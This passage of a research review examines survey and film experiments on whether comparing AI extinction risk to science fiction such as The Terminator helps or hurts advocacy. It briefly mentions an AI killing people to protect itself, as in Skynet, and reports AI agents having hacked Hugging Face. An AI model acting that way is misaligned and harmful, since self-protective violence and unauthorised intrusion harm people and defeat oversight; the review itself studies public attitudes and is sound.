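The example does refute the strong claim that science fiction always makes a cause look unserious. A subject can appear in films as silly as *Armageddon* and still win serious political support.

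### Whether the comparison is true and whether it persuades

Skluug called it "fundamentally dishonest" to deny the comparison to science fiction only because it sounds crazy. In this view, advocates should tell the truth even when it is inconvenient. Readers objected that many listeners decide within seconds whether to take an idea seriously, and that choosing which similarities to emphasise is not dishonest. Skluug agreed that the charge had been too idealistic, since people can reasonably disagree about whether one thing is "like" another.

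Advocates can more easily be honest about specific claims. "Skynet tries to kill everyone to protect itself, and some researchers worry that an AI might do that" is accurate. "The danger is nothing like the films" is inaccurate unless the speaker means a different danger. "Robots will hunt people through ruined cities" misrepresents what most advocates expect, even if it would persuade more people than the other two statements.

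An experiment can measure whether comparing AI risk to science fiction persuades people, but not whether the comparison is accurate, which depends on the films and on the details of the risk. An advocate needs to know both, since an accurate comparison might put people off and an inaccurate one might convince them. If the comparison turned out to hurt her case, she could honestly leave it out when nobody asked about it, but she would still need an honest answer for a host who plays a clip from one of the films.

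### Predictions that an experiment could refute

Survey experiments could test each premise of the argument against mentioning science fiction, and two of the claims in favor of mentioning it.

| Claim | What to vary | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| People link AI extinction risk with films | A warning about extinction from AI, or one about AI and jobs | The extinction warning brings films to mind no more often |
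| The link lowers credibility | A reminder of a film about AI, or of an unrelated film, before the same warning | People find the warning equally credible, or more so |
| An advocate's mention strengthens the link | The same warning with or without a film comparison | People think of films equally often afterwards |
| Silence or disavowal weakens the link | A comparison, a disavowal or no mention | People think of films just as often after a disavowal or silence as after a comparison |
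| Disavowal confuses people | A disavowal or no mention, before the same description of the risk | People explain the risk equally well and trust the speaker as much |
| A film conveys the stakes quickly | A film comparison, or another comparison of the same length | People are no more likely to understand that everyone could die |

The tests should measure credibility separately from concern. A reader might think that an advocate who mentions Skynet sounds silly, yet worry more about AI afterwards. A researcher who measured only one of these effects would judge the reference a success or a failure depending on which one they chose.

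An average could also hide opposite effects. If the comparison made engineers less receptive and everyone else more so, a survey of the general public might find no change. To check this, researchers would need to survey enough engineers or officials to analyse them separately, which is expensive. They would also need to word the film reference carefully, because "like *The Terminator*" and Yglesias's explanation of Skynet's motives could have different effects. So far, researchers have mostly varied other things, such as whether to call a weapon a "killer robot".

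## Experiments that vary a science-fiction label, reminder or image

Researchers have rarely compared the same AI warning with and without a film reference. Most of the closest experiments are about autonomous weapons, because critics accused the campaign against those weapons of frightening the public with science fiction.

### Calling a weapon a "killer robot"

In 2013, around the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Gregory McNeal wrote in Forbes that Human Rights Watch was using "scare tactics" and that the phrase "killer robots" was central to them. Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who also interviewed the campaigners, realised she could test this claim, since the phrase can only be a scare tactic if hearing it makes people fear the weapons more.

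She had YouGov ask 1,000 Americans how they felt about letting machines choose targets in war. Half read a question about weapons in dry military language, and the other half read one about "lethal robots", which made the machines sound more like soldiers than equipment. She also had it ask about either "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" or the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", again with 500 people per version.

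The names made almost no difference, and all the differences were within the survey's margin of error. Carpenter reported on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva that, under either name, a majority opposed the weapons and a majority supported the idea of a ban campaign. Nearly 40 percent of respondents strongly opposed the weapons. Carpenter concluded that people fear killer robots because such machines are frightening, whatever campaigners call them.

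A reader commenting on Carpenter's post raised the opposite worry, shared by advocates who avoid mentioning films. The reader thought the phrase brought the Terminator to mind and made a serious subject sound like a comic book, so that opponents could belittle it. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little effect in either direction.

The contrast between the versions was weaker than it sounds, because the dry version of the question about targets still mentioned "robotic weapons", so both halves of the sample could picture a robot. Neither version named a film. Both also described machines that decide for themselves whom to attack, which may be so alarming that a different name adds little further alarm.

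The simplest explanation is that the name "killer robots" hardly mattered. It could instead have frightened some people into opposing the weapons and struck just as many others as too silly to worry about, so that the effects cancelled out, but nothing in Carpenter's account suggests this. She also asked respondents to explain their answers in their own words, which could have revealed such opposite reactions, but her account of the wording test compares only overall opinion.

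### What 500 people per version can detect

When about half of each group of 500 gives a particular answer, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 6 points either way. Weighting the sample usually widens it a little.

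A study's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference it would usually detect, is larger than its margin of error. If the name really raised opposition by 6 points, the measured difference would fall below 6 by chance in about half of all surveys like this one, and would not be statistically significant. Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. That requires an effect of 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), which is about 9 points here.

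Carpenter's survey would therefore probably have found an effect as large as the 10-point gap that Politico measured between Harris and Trump voters. It would usually have missed one of 3 points, although 3 percent of American adults is about 8 million people. To detect a 3-point effect 80 percent of the time, a survey needs

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (2.8 / 0.03)² ≈ 4,400 people per version,

or 8,800 for a comparison of two versions.

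Researchers can reduce that number by asking each person the same questions before and after reading. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses this design to test whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, with each participant reading a packet in one of two styles between surveys. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones removes about half of the random variation, and about 2,200 people per version are enough to detect a 3-point difference. However, some participants may repeat their original answers to appear consistent.

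In the same study, some participants read material explicitly about risk, to check whether a single reading can shift opinions at all. Carpenter's survey had no such check, so her result could mean either that the name doesn't matter or that changing a few words, whichever they were, would not have shifted opinions on this subject.

### Asking about films first

Kevin Young and Carpenter looked at films more directly in a 2018 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, which they summarised for Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so they had just been thinking about films when they gave their opinion of the weapons. The other half answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also compared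 people who read "killer robots" with people who read a neutral name for the weapons.

Neither the name nor the question order significantly affected opinion in the sample as a whole. The name still had no significant effect after controlling for other influences on people's attitudes.

This may not be independent confirmation of the 2013 result. Young and Carpenter describe the earlier finding as an "exploratory analysis", and both samples had 1,000 Americans, so they may have reanalysed the same survey in more detail. If so, there is only one null result for the name.

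People who had seen many science-fiction films opposed the weapons more than other people did. Answering the film questions first strengthened opposition only among the most devoted fans.

As in other studies of viewing habits, people chose what to watch, so the difference between heavy viewers and everyone else may come from some other trait. Comparing the two question orders gives better evidence because Young and Carpenter varied the order themselves. Heavy viewers who saw the list first should otherwise resemble those who saw it last.

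But the sample can't have included many of the most devoted fans. If they were a tenth of it, about 50 saw the list first and 50 saw it last, and the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 20 points. Only a very large difference could be significant in groups that small, so a significant result probably overstates the true effect. Researchers who look at several subgroups are also more likely to find an effect in one of them by chance.

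Still, the people who know the films best became more opposed to the weapons after seeing the list. The credibility argument, that being reminded of films makes a danger seem silly, implies they should have become less opposed. One possible explanation is that fans have vivid examples to draw on, while a list of titles means little to someone who has seen few of the films. Another is that fans take science fiction more seriously than most people do. An official who saw *The Terminator* once and found it ridiculous might react quite differently.

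Respondents also explained their opinions in their own words. Most gave moral or practical reasons for fearing the weapons, and only a few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans mainly fear the weapons themselves and that campaigners' language isn't responsible. However, people can be wrong about what influenced them. Someone whose idea of a robot soldier comes from films might well write only that a machine shouldn't decide who dies.

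The list was a mild reminder. Respondents ticked the names of some films, but nobody told them whether the weapons were like those in the films. They had no claim to react to, unlike people who hear an advocate say "this is basically Skynet" and can find the comparison convincing or absurd.

### Pictures of film villains beside a warning

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that put film references, in the form of pictures, next to a sentence about the end of humanity. The experiment was part of the March 2020 survey of 1,936 Americans that also asked what AI brought to mind.

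Everyone read a short definition of AI, and Bingaman and colleagues randomly varied the text and pictures that came with it. One group saw no pictures. A second saw Amazon's Echo Dot speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, and a third saw two real, mildly human-looking household robots. The fourth saw a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the AI villain of a 2015 *Avengers* film. Combining these four picture conditions with four texts made 16 groups of about 120 people each.

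Participants then answered questions about AI's development, research funding and a possible ban. These questions make up the survey's scale of support for AI, which runs from 0 to 4.

| Text after the definition | People | Average support for AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 2.50 |
| Promise: AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many problems | 504 | 2.59 |
| Warning: AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity" | 490 | 2.41 |
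| Both, in random order | 473 | 2.55 |

The only statistically significant difference was between the promise and the warning (0.18 points). People who read that AI could end humanity did not support it significantly less than people who read only the definition.

The researchers had predicted that the film villains would lower support, but the pictures had no clear effect on their own. Their effect depended on the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the promise and saw the Echo Dot and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among people who read the warning and saw the Terminator and Ultron.

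That half-point gap overstates the effect of the film pictures, because the two groups also read different texts and were the highest and lowest of 16 groups. Even if the texts and pictures had no effect, the highest and lowest of 16 groups this size would typically be about 0.3 points apart.

A fairer comparison includes only people who read the warning. They averaged 2.41 overall, so those who saw other pictures or none must have averaged about 2.48, roughly a quarter of a point more than those who saw the film villains. The margin of error on this difference is a little under 0.2, so it would normally count as significant. However, this comparison singles out the lowest group after the results were known, which tends to exaggerate an effect, so the difference would probably be smaller if the experiment were repeated.

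People who saw pictures of the Terminator with the warning supported AI less than other people who read the same warning. If the pictures had made the warning look ridiculous, they should have supported it more. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that the matching text may have helped people interpret the pictures, which may have been ambiguous on their own.

However, the experiment doesn't show that fiction lowered support, because the film villains were also menacing, while the speaker and household robots were harmless. A photograph of a real armed robot might have lowered support just as much. Separating the two effects would have required an equally frightening picture that wasn't from a film.

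The overall averages may also hide differences between groups of people. Bingaman and colleagues checked whether the results varied with sex, education, age, party and attendance at religious services. The effect of the pictures differed between men and women, and the combined effect of text and pictures differed by sex and by age. The researchers report these differences in a note but don't give their direction, so advocates can't use them to decide which audiences should get a Skynet reference. The differences are still a reason to doubt that a film reference affects everyone alike.

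Every participant saw the material once and answered immediately. Someone who has since started using chatbots might now find a picture of Ultron less relevant to AI, or find the warning easier to believe.

### News articles without a film reference

Obozintsev had run a smaller experiment with a similar design in her 2018 thesis, which Brewer supervised. She randomly assigned 176 students to read one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. One version described benefits, for instance in healthcare, and another described dangers, such as insurers charging depressed customers more. A third described both, and the fourth described neither.

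Unlike the larger studies, she asked how worried the students were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Their answers didn't differ significantly between the versions. But none of the versions compared AI with a film, and reading about insurance premiums gives students no obvious reason to fear extinction.

The experiment's only significant result was that students felt more hopeful and enthusiastic after reading about both benefits and dangers. Obozintsev suggested that admitting the dangers might have made the article more credible. That would be encouraging for advocates who want to acknowledge their audience's doubts before making their case. But she ran about 36 tests, so about two significant results would be expected by chance alone. The sample was also too small to detect an effect as modest as the one Bingaman and colleagues later found for text.

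Students in every group mentioned robots taking over, *The Terminator* and Skynet when Obozintsev asked what AI made them think of. Which version of the article they had read made no clear difference. She thought these associations might be too deeply rooted for a single article to change. If she is right, briefly mentioning a film to such an audience would have little effect, and avoiding the reference wouldn't help, because they already have the film in mind.

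Her thesis also includes a sample of 64 stories about AI from four American news outlets. Nine mentioned a fictional AI, and five of those nine presented AI as a danger that could get out of control. Readers who come across the Terminator in a news story will therefore often see it alongside a warning, and that combination produced the lowest support for AI in the later experiment.

### Changing the facts instead of the name

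*Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) defends an earlier experiment that tested whether information about autonomous weapons changes Americans' support for them. Horowitz told some respondents that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Others read that the weapons were no more effective, or answered without any such context. Support rose when Horowitz presented the weapons as more necessary.

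The dispute between Horowitz and Carpenter began with a clause of the Hague Convention that asks states to consider the "dictates of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch had cited the clause, and Carpenter had run her survey to find out whether the public opposed the weapons. Horowitz thought his results made it too early to claim that public opposition proved a violation of the clause.

Carpenter objected on Duck of Minerva that leading questions can't reveal people's consciences. She also thought the design favoured the weapons. Horowitz had asked people to assume the weapons had various advantages, but never that they malfunctioned or killed civilians, which respondents in her own survey had feared. She argued that the best evidence in his study came from people who received no extra context. Of these, 48 percent opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were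 unsure, which was broadly similar to her results.

Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He wanted to know whether opinion would change once politicians began arguing about the weapons, and most people know so little about the subject that how leaders present it is likely to matter. He expected versions in which the weapons were worse to increase opposition, but he left them out because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons, so the harder test was whether anything could raise support.

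Carpenter's neutral question is better for finding out what people think before anyone tries to persuade them, while Horowitz's method is better for finding out what might change their minds. But Horowitz can't say which side would win a real debate, because he gave people only one side's best arguments. A researcher testing film references could make the same mistake by testing only Yglesias's careful explanation of Skynet's motives. She would then learn little about what happens when an advocate simply says that AI is like *The Terminator*.

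Together, the studies suggest that information about what a weapon does matters more than its name. The evidence is indirect because no experiment seems to have varied both. Carpenter used a representative sample, while Horowitz used a convenience sample of people who were easy to recruit. The scenarios in this kind of research may also inflate support. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a 2026 cross-national study, earlier experiments relied almost entirely on American respondents and often described the targets as terrorists, whom many people would be happy to see attacked by any means.

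### From weapons and AI research to extinction

These experiments measured whether people wanted autonomous weapons or supported AI. An advocate who warns about extinction needs people to believe a prediction, and a film reference could affect belief differently from support.

Advocates fear that a film reference will make people think AI could not possibly kill everyone. An experiment on approval of autonomous weapons could miss this effect entirely, because the survey question presents the weapons as something that armies have or could soon have. Respondents only have to decide whether they approve. Calling the weapon a "killer robot" may sound silly, but it gives them little reason to doubt that anyone could build it. People who hear that AI could kill everyone have to decide whether that is possible at all.

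Many people also have settled views about weapons. Horowitz pointed out that someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, whether or not autonomy bothers them. That person will give the same answer whatever the pollster calls the weapon. Fewer people have firm views on how likely AI is to cause extinction, as shown by how much their answers vary with the wording and format of the question. A film reference might therefore change more minds about extinction than it did about weapons, in either direction.

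Support for AI is also a poor measure of belief that AI could cause extinction. Someone who reads the warning, sees the Terminator and becomes convinced that AI could kill everyone might want to ban it, which would lower their score on Bingaman and colleagues' scale. They might also want the government to fund AI safety research, which could raise it. Someone who expects AI to take their job could get the lowest possible score without believing it could cause extinction.

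None of these experiments measured a speaker's credibility either. The words came from a pollster, and respondents had no reason to wonder whether films had influenced the pollster's views.

These results make it less likely that science-fiction language shifts opinion much in either direction, at least when people meet it once in a survey. A film reminder or picture did seem to matter in two cases, among heavy viewers of science fiction and alongside the warning about humanity. In both, people became more hostile to the technology, which is the opposite of what the argument for avoiding films predicts. But both results come from small subgroups and concern attitudes to technology, so they are weak evidence that film references help warnings about extinction.

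### Film references in warnings about extinction

No published experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to have added, removed or disavowed a film reference in a warning about AI extinction while keeping the rest of the message the same. The effect of saying "this is not like *The Terminator*" is therefore unknown, although Piper and many other advocates have said it.

The nearest attempt is a message test from the summer of 2026, described in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). The research firm used focus groups and a dial test, in which people listen to a speech and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The firm had planned to begin with people's everyday concerns about AI, move on to catastrophic risks and then argue for regulation. It found that people also needed a real example of harm before the catastrophic risks seemed plausible to them.

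In the second round, Engagious told participants about the AI agents that had hacked Hugging Face. The dial-test script also acknowledged that the risk sounded like "science fiction" and "Hollywood". Participants began to mention films and series unprompted, including *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, *Star Trek* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a 1986 film in which machines turn on people.

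Engagious linked these remarks to the Hugging Face hacking story but thought the script might also have prompted them. Both were new in that round, so there is no way to separate their effects. If the script prompted the remarks, then acknowledging the resemblance to fiction does bring films to mind, as the argument against disavowal assumes. If the hacking story prompted them, advocates can't keep films out of the conversation by not mentioning them, because a true account of what AI has already done can remind people of them.

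Engagious reports that the real hacking example made catastrophic risks seem more plausible, in the same round in which participants were naming films. Thinking of *The Terminator* evidently didn't stop the audience as a whole from taking the risk more seriously, though it may have held some people back. No group heard the hacking story without the remarks about Hollywood, so the test can't show how persuasive the story would have been by itself.

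## What watching science fiction does to attitudes

A brief reference to *The Terminator* in an advocate's speech could affect listeners quite differently from the science fiction they have already watched and read over the years. Someone who has seen fifty films about robots may like the idea of robots and still think a speaker who mentions Skynet sounds silly.

### People choose what they watch

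The effect of fiction on attitudes is hard to study because people choose their own films and books. PsyPost's *Reading The Hunger Games can reduce prejudice and promote collective action* describes how Italian researchers faced this problem with *The Hunger Games*, a series of novels in which a rich capital forces teenagers from poor districts to fight to the death. The books might make readers angry about inequality, but people who are already angry about it might also be more likely to read them.

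Suppose a school has 200 pupils, and 100 of them are already angry about inequality. Sixty of the angry pupils and 20 of the others then read the series, and it changes nobody's mind. A survey would find that 75 percent of readers (60 of 80) are angry, compared with 33 percent of non-readers (40 of 120). The books would seem to have made pupils angry, although the difference came entirely from which pupils read them.

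The researchers dealt with this by randomly dividing 89 high-school students into two groups and having one read the books as schoolwork. Researchers can't randomly assign a lifetime of films, so most studies of exposure rely on surveys. They can compare people of the same age, education and politics, but they can't adjust for a trait they didn't measure. Interviewing the same people twice helps, because an opinion someone forms in September can't have caused them to watch films the previous March.

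### Viewing habits and opinions of AI

Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 people in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again six months later, measuring support for AI both times on the same scale from 0 to 4. In March they also asked how often people watched science-fiction films and shows, with four possible answers from less than a few times a month to nearly every day.

Each step up in viewing went with 0.02 points more support in the autumn, after adjustment for each person's support in March and for traits such as age and politics. The heaviest viewers were three steps above the lightest, so the gap between them was about 0.06 points, with a margin of error of nearly 0.2. Watching a lot of science fiction therefore didn't predict a noticeable change in either direction.

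This kind of test can miss the influence of something seen years earlier. If a woman has distrusted AI since she saw *The Terminator* in 1984, her March 2020 answer already reflects that distrust, so adjusting for that answer removes the film's effect. But heavy viewers didn't support AI significantly more or less than other people in March either. They were more likely to name a fictional AI when asked what came to mind, though no more likely to mention AI getting out of control.

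Among respondents who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted higher autumn support for frequent viewers of science fiction (2.89) than for people who seldom or never watched it (2.30). Among frequent viewers, however, it predicted lower support for those who regularly talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues (1.77) than for those who hardly ever did (2.65).

Brewer and colleagues suggest that the mostly favourable news about AI at the time encouraged fans to think of helpful machines, while conversations focused on menacing ones. They didn't record any conversations, so this is a guess. The combinations of habits also mattered very little overall, since adding them to the model raised the explained variation in autumn support only from 48.5 to 49.3 percent.

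A later survey found a clearer link between watching science fiction and attitudes to AI, both favorable and critical. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2022 survey of 1,035 American adults about AI image generators. On scales from 0 to 4, the most frequent viewers of science fiction scored about 0.4 points higher than the least frequent on support for AI art, and about 0.2 points higher on the belief that image generators would take artists' jobs and steal their styles.

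People who watch science fiction may be keener on a technology and also expect more harm from it. This makes the 2020 result less informative about AI risk than it first seems, because support for AI could stay the same while belief in its dangers rose. The 2022 survey can't show that science fiction causes these attitudes, because people who are interested in technology probably watch more science fiction and also know more about the arguments over AI art.

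Neither survey asked whether something familiar from films could really happen. Researchers came closer in February 2024, when they asked 1,015 American adults about uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. Frequent viewers of science fiction supported both more than other people did. They were also slightly more likely to think people would develop the technology to transform planets, but not significantly more likely to expect mind uploading. Those who reported feeling more immersed when watching science fiction rated both developments as more likely.

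If fans treated everything in films as fantasy, they should have been more sceptical than other people about both technologies. But they may have expected what they hoped for, since many would presumably love to see a habitable Mars. Few people hope for extinction, so the same habit could make fans underrate the risk. The respondents also answered only once, so the survey can't show that they watched science fiction before they formed these expectations.

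Surveys on other subjects mostly find that science fiction fans support new technology, including gene editing and robotic space probes, more than other people do. The heavy viewers in Young and Carpenter's study were the exception, opposing autonomous weapons more than other people did. Fans may generally like new technology but dislike the machines that films most often show killing people. If so, whether science fiction makes people fear AI would depend on which AI they had in mind.

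### How students in Budapest used films to picture the future

Interviews can show how people use the stories they know. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest who were not studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Half of the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and half in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very negative future involving robots and AI, then a very positive one, and separately asked what the student actually expected.

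Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. It helped them describe bad futures in detail, often just by naming *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, but they struggled to describe good ones beyond saying that life would be easier. Only 15 of the students said they liked science fiction. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Surveys that measure exposure by asking what people watch can miss this influence, since somebody who never watches science fiction can pick up its plots from jokes and conversations.

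Most of the students thought science fiction exaggerated a real problem, and they typically placed its worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away. Only six called it entirely unrealistic, and only two called it highly realistic. A student with the majority view might agree that AI could turn on humanity and still see no reason for a government to act this decade. An advocate would not change her mind by correcting her view of the plot, because she doubts the timing.

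Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble film plots, which many advocates fear, though the study didn't test this. A few students said the films' negativity had made them more positive about AI, but they were reacting to films, and nobody in the interviews gave them a serious warning.

The sample was 60 educated young people from one city, so the counts don't represent the Hungarian public or any other. Asking about a disaster involving robots also encourages people to think of films. The later group of students relied less on films and more on their own experience with tools such as ChatGPT. This could partly be because the interviewers spoke to different students each time, but a film from 1984 would plausibly matter less to someone who talks to an AI every day.

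### Showing people a friendly robot

Experiments can avoid self-selection by choosing what people watch. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to one of two full-length films. Twenty-nine saw *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief who befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film unrelated to robots, about a man who claims to have invented a time machine.

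The robot film gave students a much clearer idea of what such robots could do for elderly people. They scored a full point higher than the others on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they weren't significantly more willing to use a care robot. The difference was 0.16 points right after the film and 0.12 two weeks later, with a margin of error of about half a point each time.

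Appel and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the film increased willingness indirectly. They traced a chain with three links. Watching the film raised clarity by 1.00 point, each extra point of clarity went with a 0.38-point stronger feeling that such robots fitted the student's own values and life, and each point of that feeling went with 0.79 points more willingness. Multiplying the links gives the indirect effect:

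1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30 points.

The figure was 0.32 two weeks later, and both were statistically significant.

Random assignment supports only the first link. Students who already liked robots may have paid more attention to what robots can do and also been more willing to use one, which would produce the other two links even if clarity did not affect willingness. Appel and colleagues point out that understanding a technology better can put people off it, which could cancel out the indirect benefit, and the study was too small to settle the matter.

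The more useful result for somebody who warns about AI is that people kept a clear picture for two weeks with no detectable change in what they wanted to do. A film can teach someone what an AI takeover looks like without convincing them that anyone should prepare for one. *Robot and Frank* is a gentle film, though, and Appel and colleagues thought a story about dangerous technology might produce more negative reactions.

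### Showing people a violent uprising

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on darker stories. Some participants were given passages and film clips from *The Hunger Games*, whose heroine ends up at the centre of a rebellion, while a control group saw no story. Everyone then rated how justifiable various actions were against a government that people perceive as unjust. The table gives average ratings from 0 (never justifiable) to 100 (always justifiable) for the 550 people in these two groups across the three experiments.

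| Action | After *The Hunger Games* | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Property damage | 34 | 28 |
| Cyberattacks | 34 | 30 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

The story raised ratings for violence by 6 or 7 points but did not raise ratings for peaceful disobedience. Jones and Paris counted only increases as evidence for their hypothesis, which makes it easier to reach statistical significance, but the two results on violence would also be significant in a test that counted changes in either direction. In the first experiment they also tested *Divergent*, another series about young rebels. They reported in Good Authority that both stories increased support for violent political action by about eight percentage points.

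The third experiment was less convincing by itself. Ratings for both kinds of violence were about 5 points higher than in the control group, which wasn't statistically significant with 155 people. Jones and Paris also gave some people an account of real protests in Thailand. Those who had seen the fictional uprising rated violent protest 7 points higher than those who had read about the real protests, so knowing that a story is invented doesn't stop it from influencing people. But the two stories differed in many other ways, including how much readers were likely to care about the characters.

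People who already knew *The Hunger Games* were also somewhat more accepting of violence than people who didn't, whichever group they were in. That comparison is subject to self-selection, unlike the one in the table. Jones and Paris couldn't tell whether the passages and clips worked better on people who knew the series or on newcomers. This matters to advocates because a reference to *The Terminator* depends on the audience already knowing something about it.

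Jones and Paris found no sign that stories about monstrous governments reduce trust in real politicians, as is commonly believed. Average trust was 39 out of 100 after *The Hunger Games* and 37 without it. Participants became more willing to justify violence against an unjust government, but they did not think worse of their own politicians. Whether AI could kill everyone is also a question about the real world, as is whether politicians can be trusted, and these experiments give little reason to think that a story would change someone's answer.

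### A film about nuclear war

*The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, is closer in subject to an extinction warning. A film like this could make people more worried about a danger they rarely thought about, or make it a major subject of national debate. But its audience already knew that nuclear weapons existed outside fiction and had destroyed two Japanese cities.

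Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone may well wonder whether the danger is real. Even if *The Day After* had greatly increased support for disarmament, that would show only what fiction can do once people accept that a danger exists. The asteroid films of 1998 also depicted a danger that people already accepted.

Anyone measuring the effect of a national broadcast would also face self-selection, since people worried about nuclear war might have been especially keen to watch or to avoid it. Interviewing the same people before and after would help with this, but people who missed the film could still read about it or hear about it at work. If the publicity worried them too, comparing them with viewers would understate the film's effect.

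### From watching a film to hearing its name

There is some evidence that science fiction fans react more strongly to a warning, and a speaker may be able to guess how many of them are in her audience. In the AI art survey, Brewer and colleagues showed some respondents a tweet by an artist who was "extremely concerned" about image generators. The tweet lowered support for AI art by about 0.3 points on average, and by significantly more among people who watched a lot of science fiction.

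In Young and Carpenter's study, the most devoted science-fiction fans also became more hostile to autonomous weapons after seeing a list of films. Neither result suggests that fans find warnings about technology easier to dismiss. But the artist's tweet didn't mention a film, and Brewer and colleagues tested 24 combinations of three traits, four tweets and two opinion scales, so one could easily look important by chance.

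None of these exposure studies measured how likely people thought extinction from AI was, or how credible they found someone who warned about it. Their results are more useful for deciding whether to fund a new film, as Yglesias suggested, than for deciding whether to mention an old one. A film-maker would have two hours to make an audience care about the characters, whereas a speaker who says "like *The Terminator*" has only a few words and depends on what her listeners already think of the film.

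## Experiments on extinction messages that do not mention science fiction

If the claim that AI might kill everyone is itself what puts people off, leaving out *The Terminator* won't help an advocate, and she may blame the film for a failure it didn't cause. Since 2024, researchers have run several experiments on warnings about extinction or catastrophe without varying any reference to films. People who read such warnings tend to take the risk a little more seriously, but extinction comes last when researchers ask which message about AI would make people act.

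### Headlines about catastrophe

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract the public from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

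Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would match in tone and political slant.

Everyone then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each kind of outcome, which Hoes and Gilardi call "capability". After the first experiment, they worried that the rating mixed up how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about its likelihood in the next ten years and its impact if it happened.

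In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by an average of 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.25 points on the same scale and by 0.31 points on a scale from 1 to 10, a smaller shift relative to the scale's length.

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if none of them were true, about three would have looked significant by chance, so they also applied a stricter standard that accounts for the number of tests. Both five-point results met that standard, but the ten-point result did not.

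The headlines shifted people's views slightly towards the warning. The control group read nothing, so part of the effect may have come from reading any alarming news about AI. The article also includes no comparable estimate of how the headlines changed the perceived likelihood of a catastrophe within ten years, a measure closer to the extinction claim than a rating of what AI is capable of.

The headlines had mixed effects on how people rated AI's present harms. In the first experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points out of 5. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. This result just missed the stricter standard and is the best evidence the critics have. But in the third and largest experiment, they rated that impact 0.11 points higher. The significance level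 that Hoes and Gilardi report implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, which makes a true fall of 0.42 unlikely.

Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Participants still rated immediate harm as more likely than existential harm after reading about existential threats.

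This answers only part of the complaint. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time for new laws. Extinction could therefore crowd out other subjects in the news and in parliament even if no citizen became less worried about them.

Hoes and Gilardi also recorded whether people supported and signed a petition for responsible AI development and, in the second experiment, whether they supported AI regulation. The article focuses on the ratings, so it does not establish whether people who took the risk more seriously also acted on it.

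### Longer warnings

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* surveyed 97 Americans between January and May 2026. They read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harm to society. One passage claimed that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Before and after reading, they answered questions on subjects such as whether humans could lose control of AI and whether safety testing works.

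The participants who read excerpts warning about AI changed their views of it substantially. Among the other participants, who read neutral articles, describing AI in human terms made little or no difference. Reading a strong warning in one sitting can therefore change opinions, but the excerpts covered several kinds of harm, so the extinction claim may not have caused the change. The participants were also unusually attentive, since the researchers paid them $16.50 each and excluded anyone who failed a reading test.

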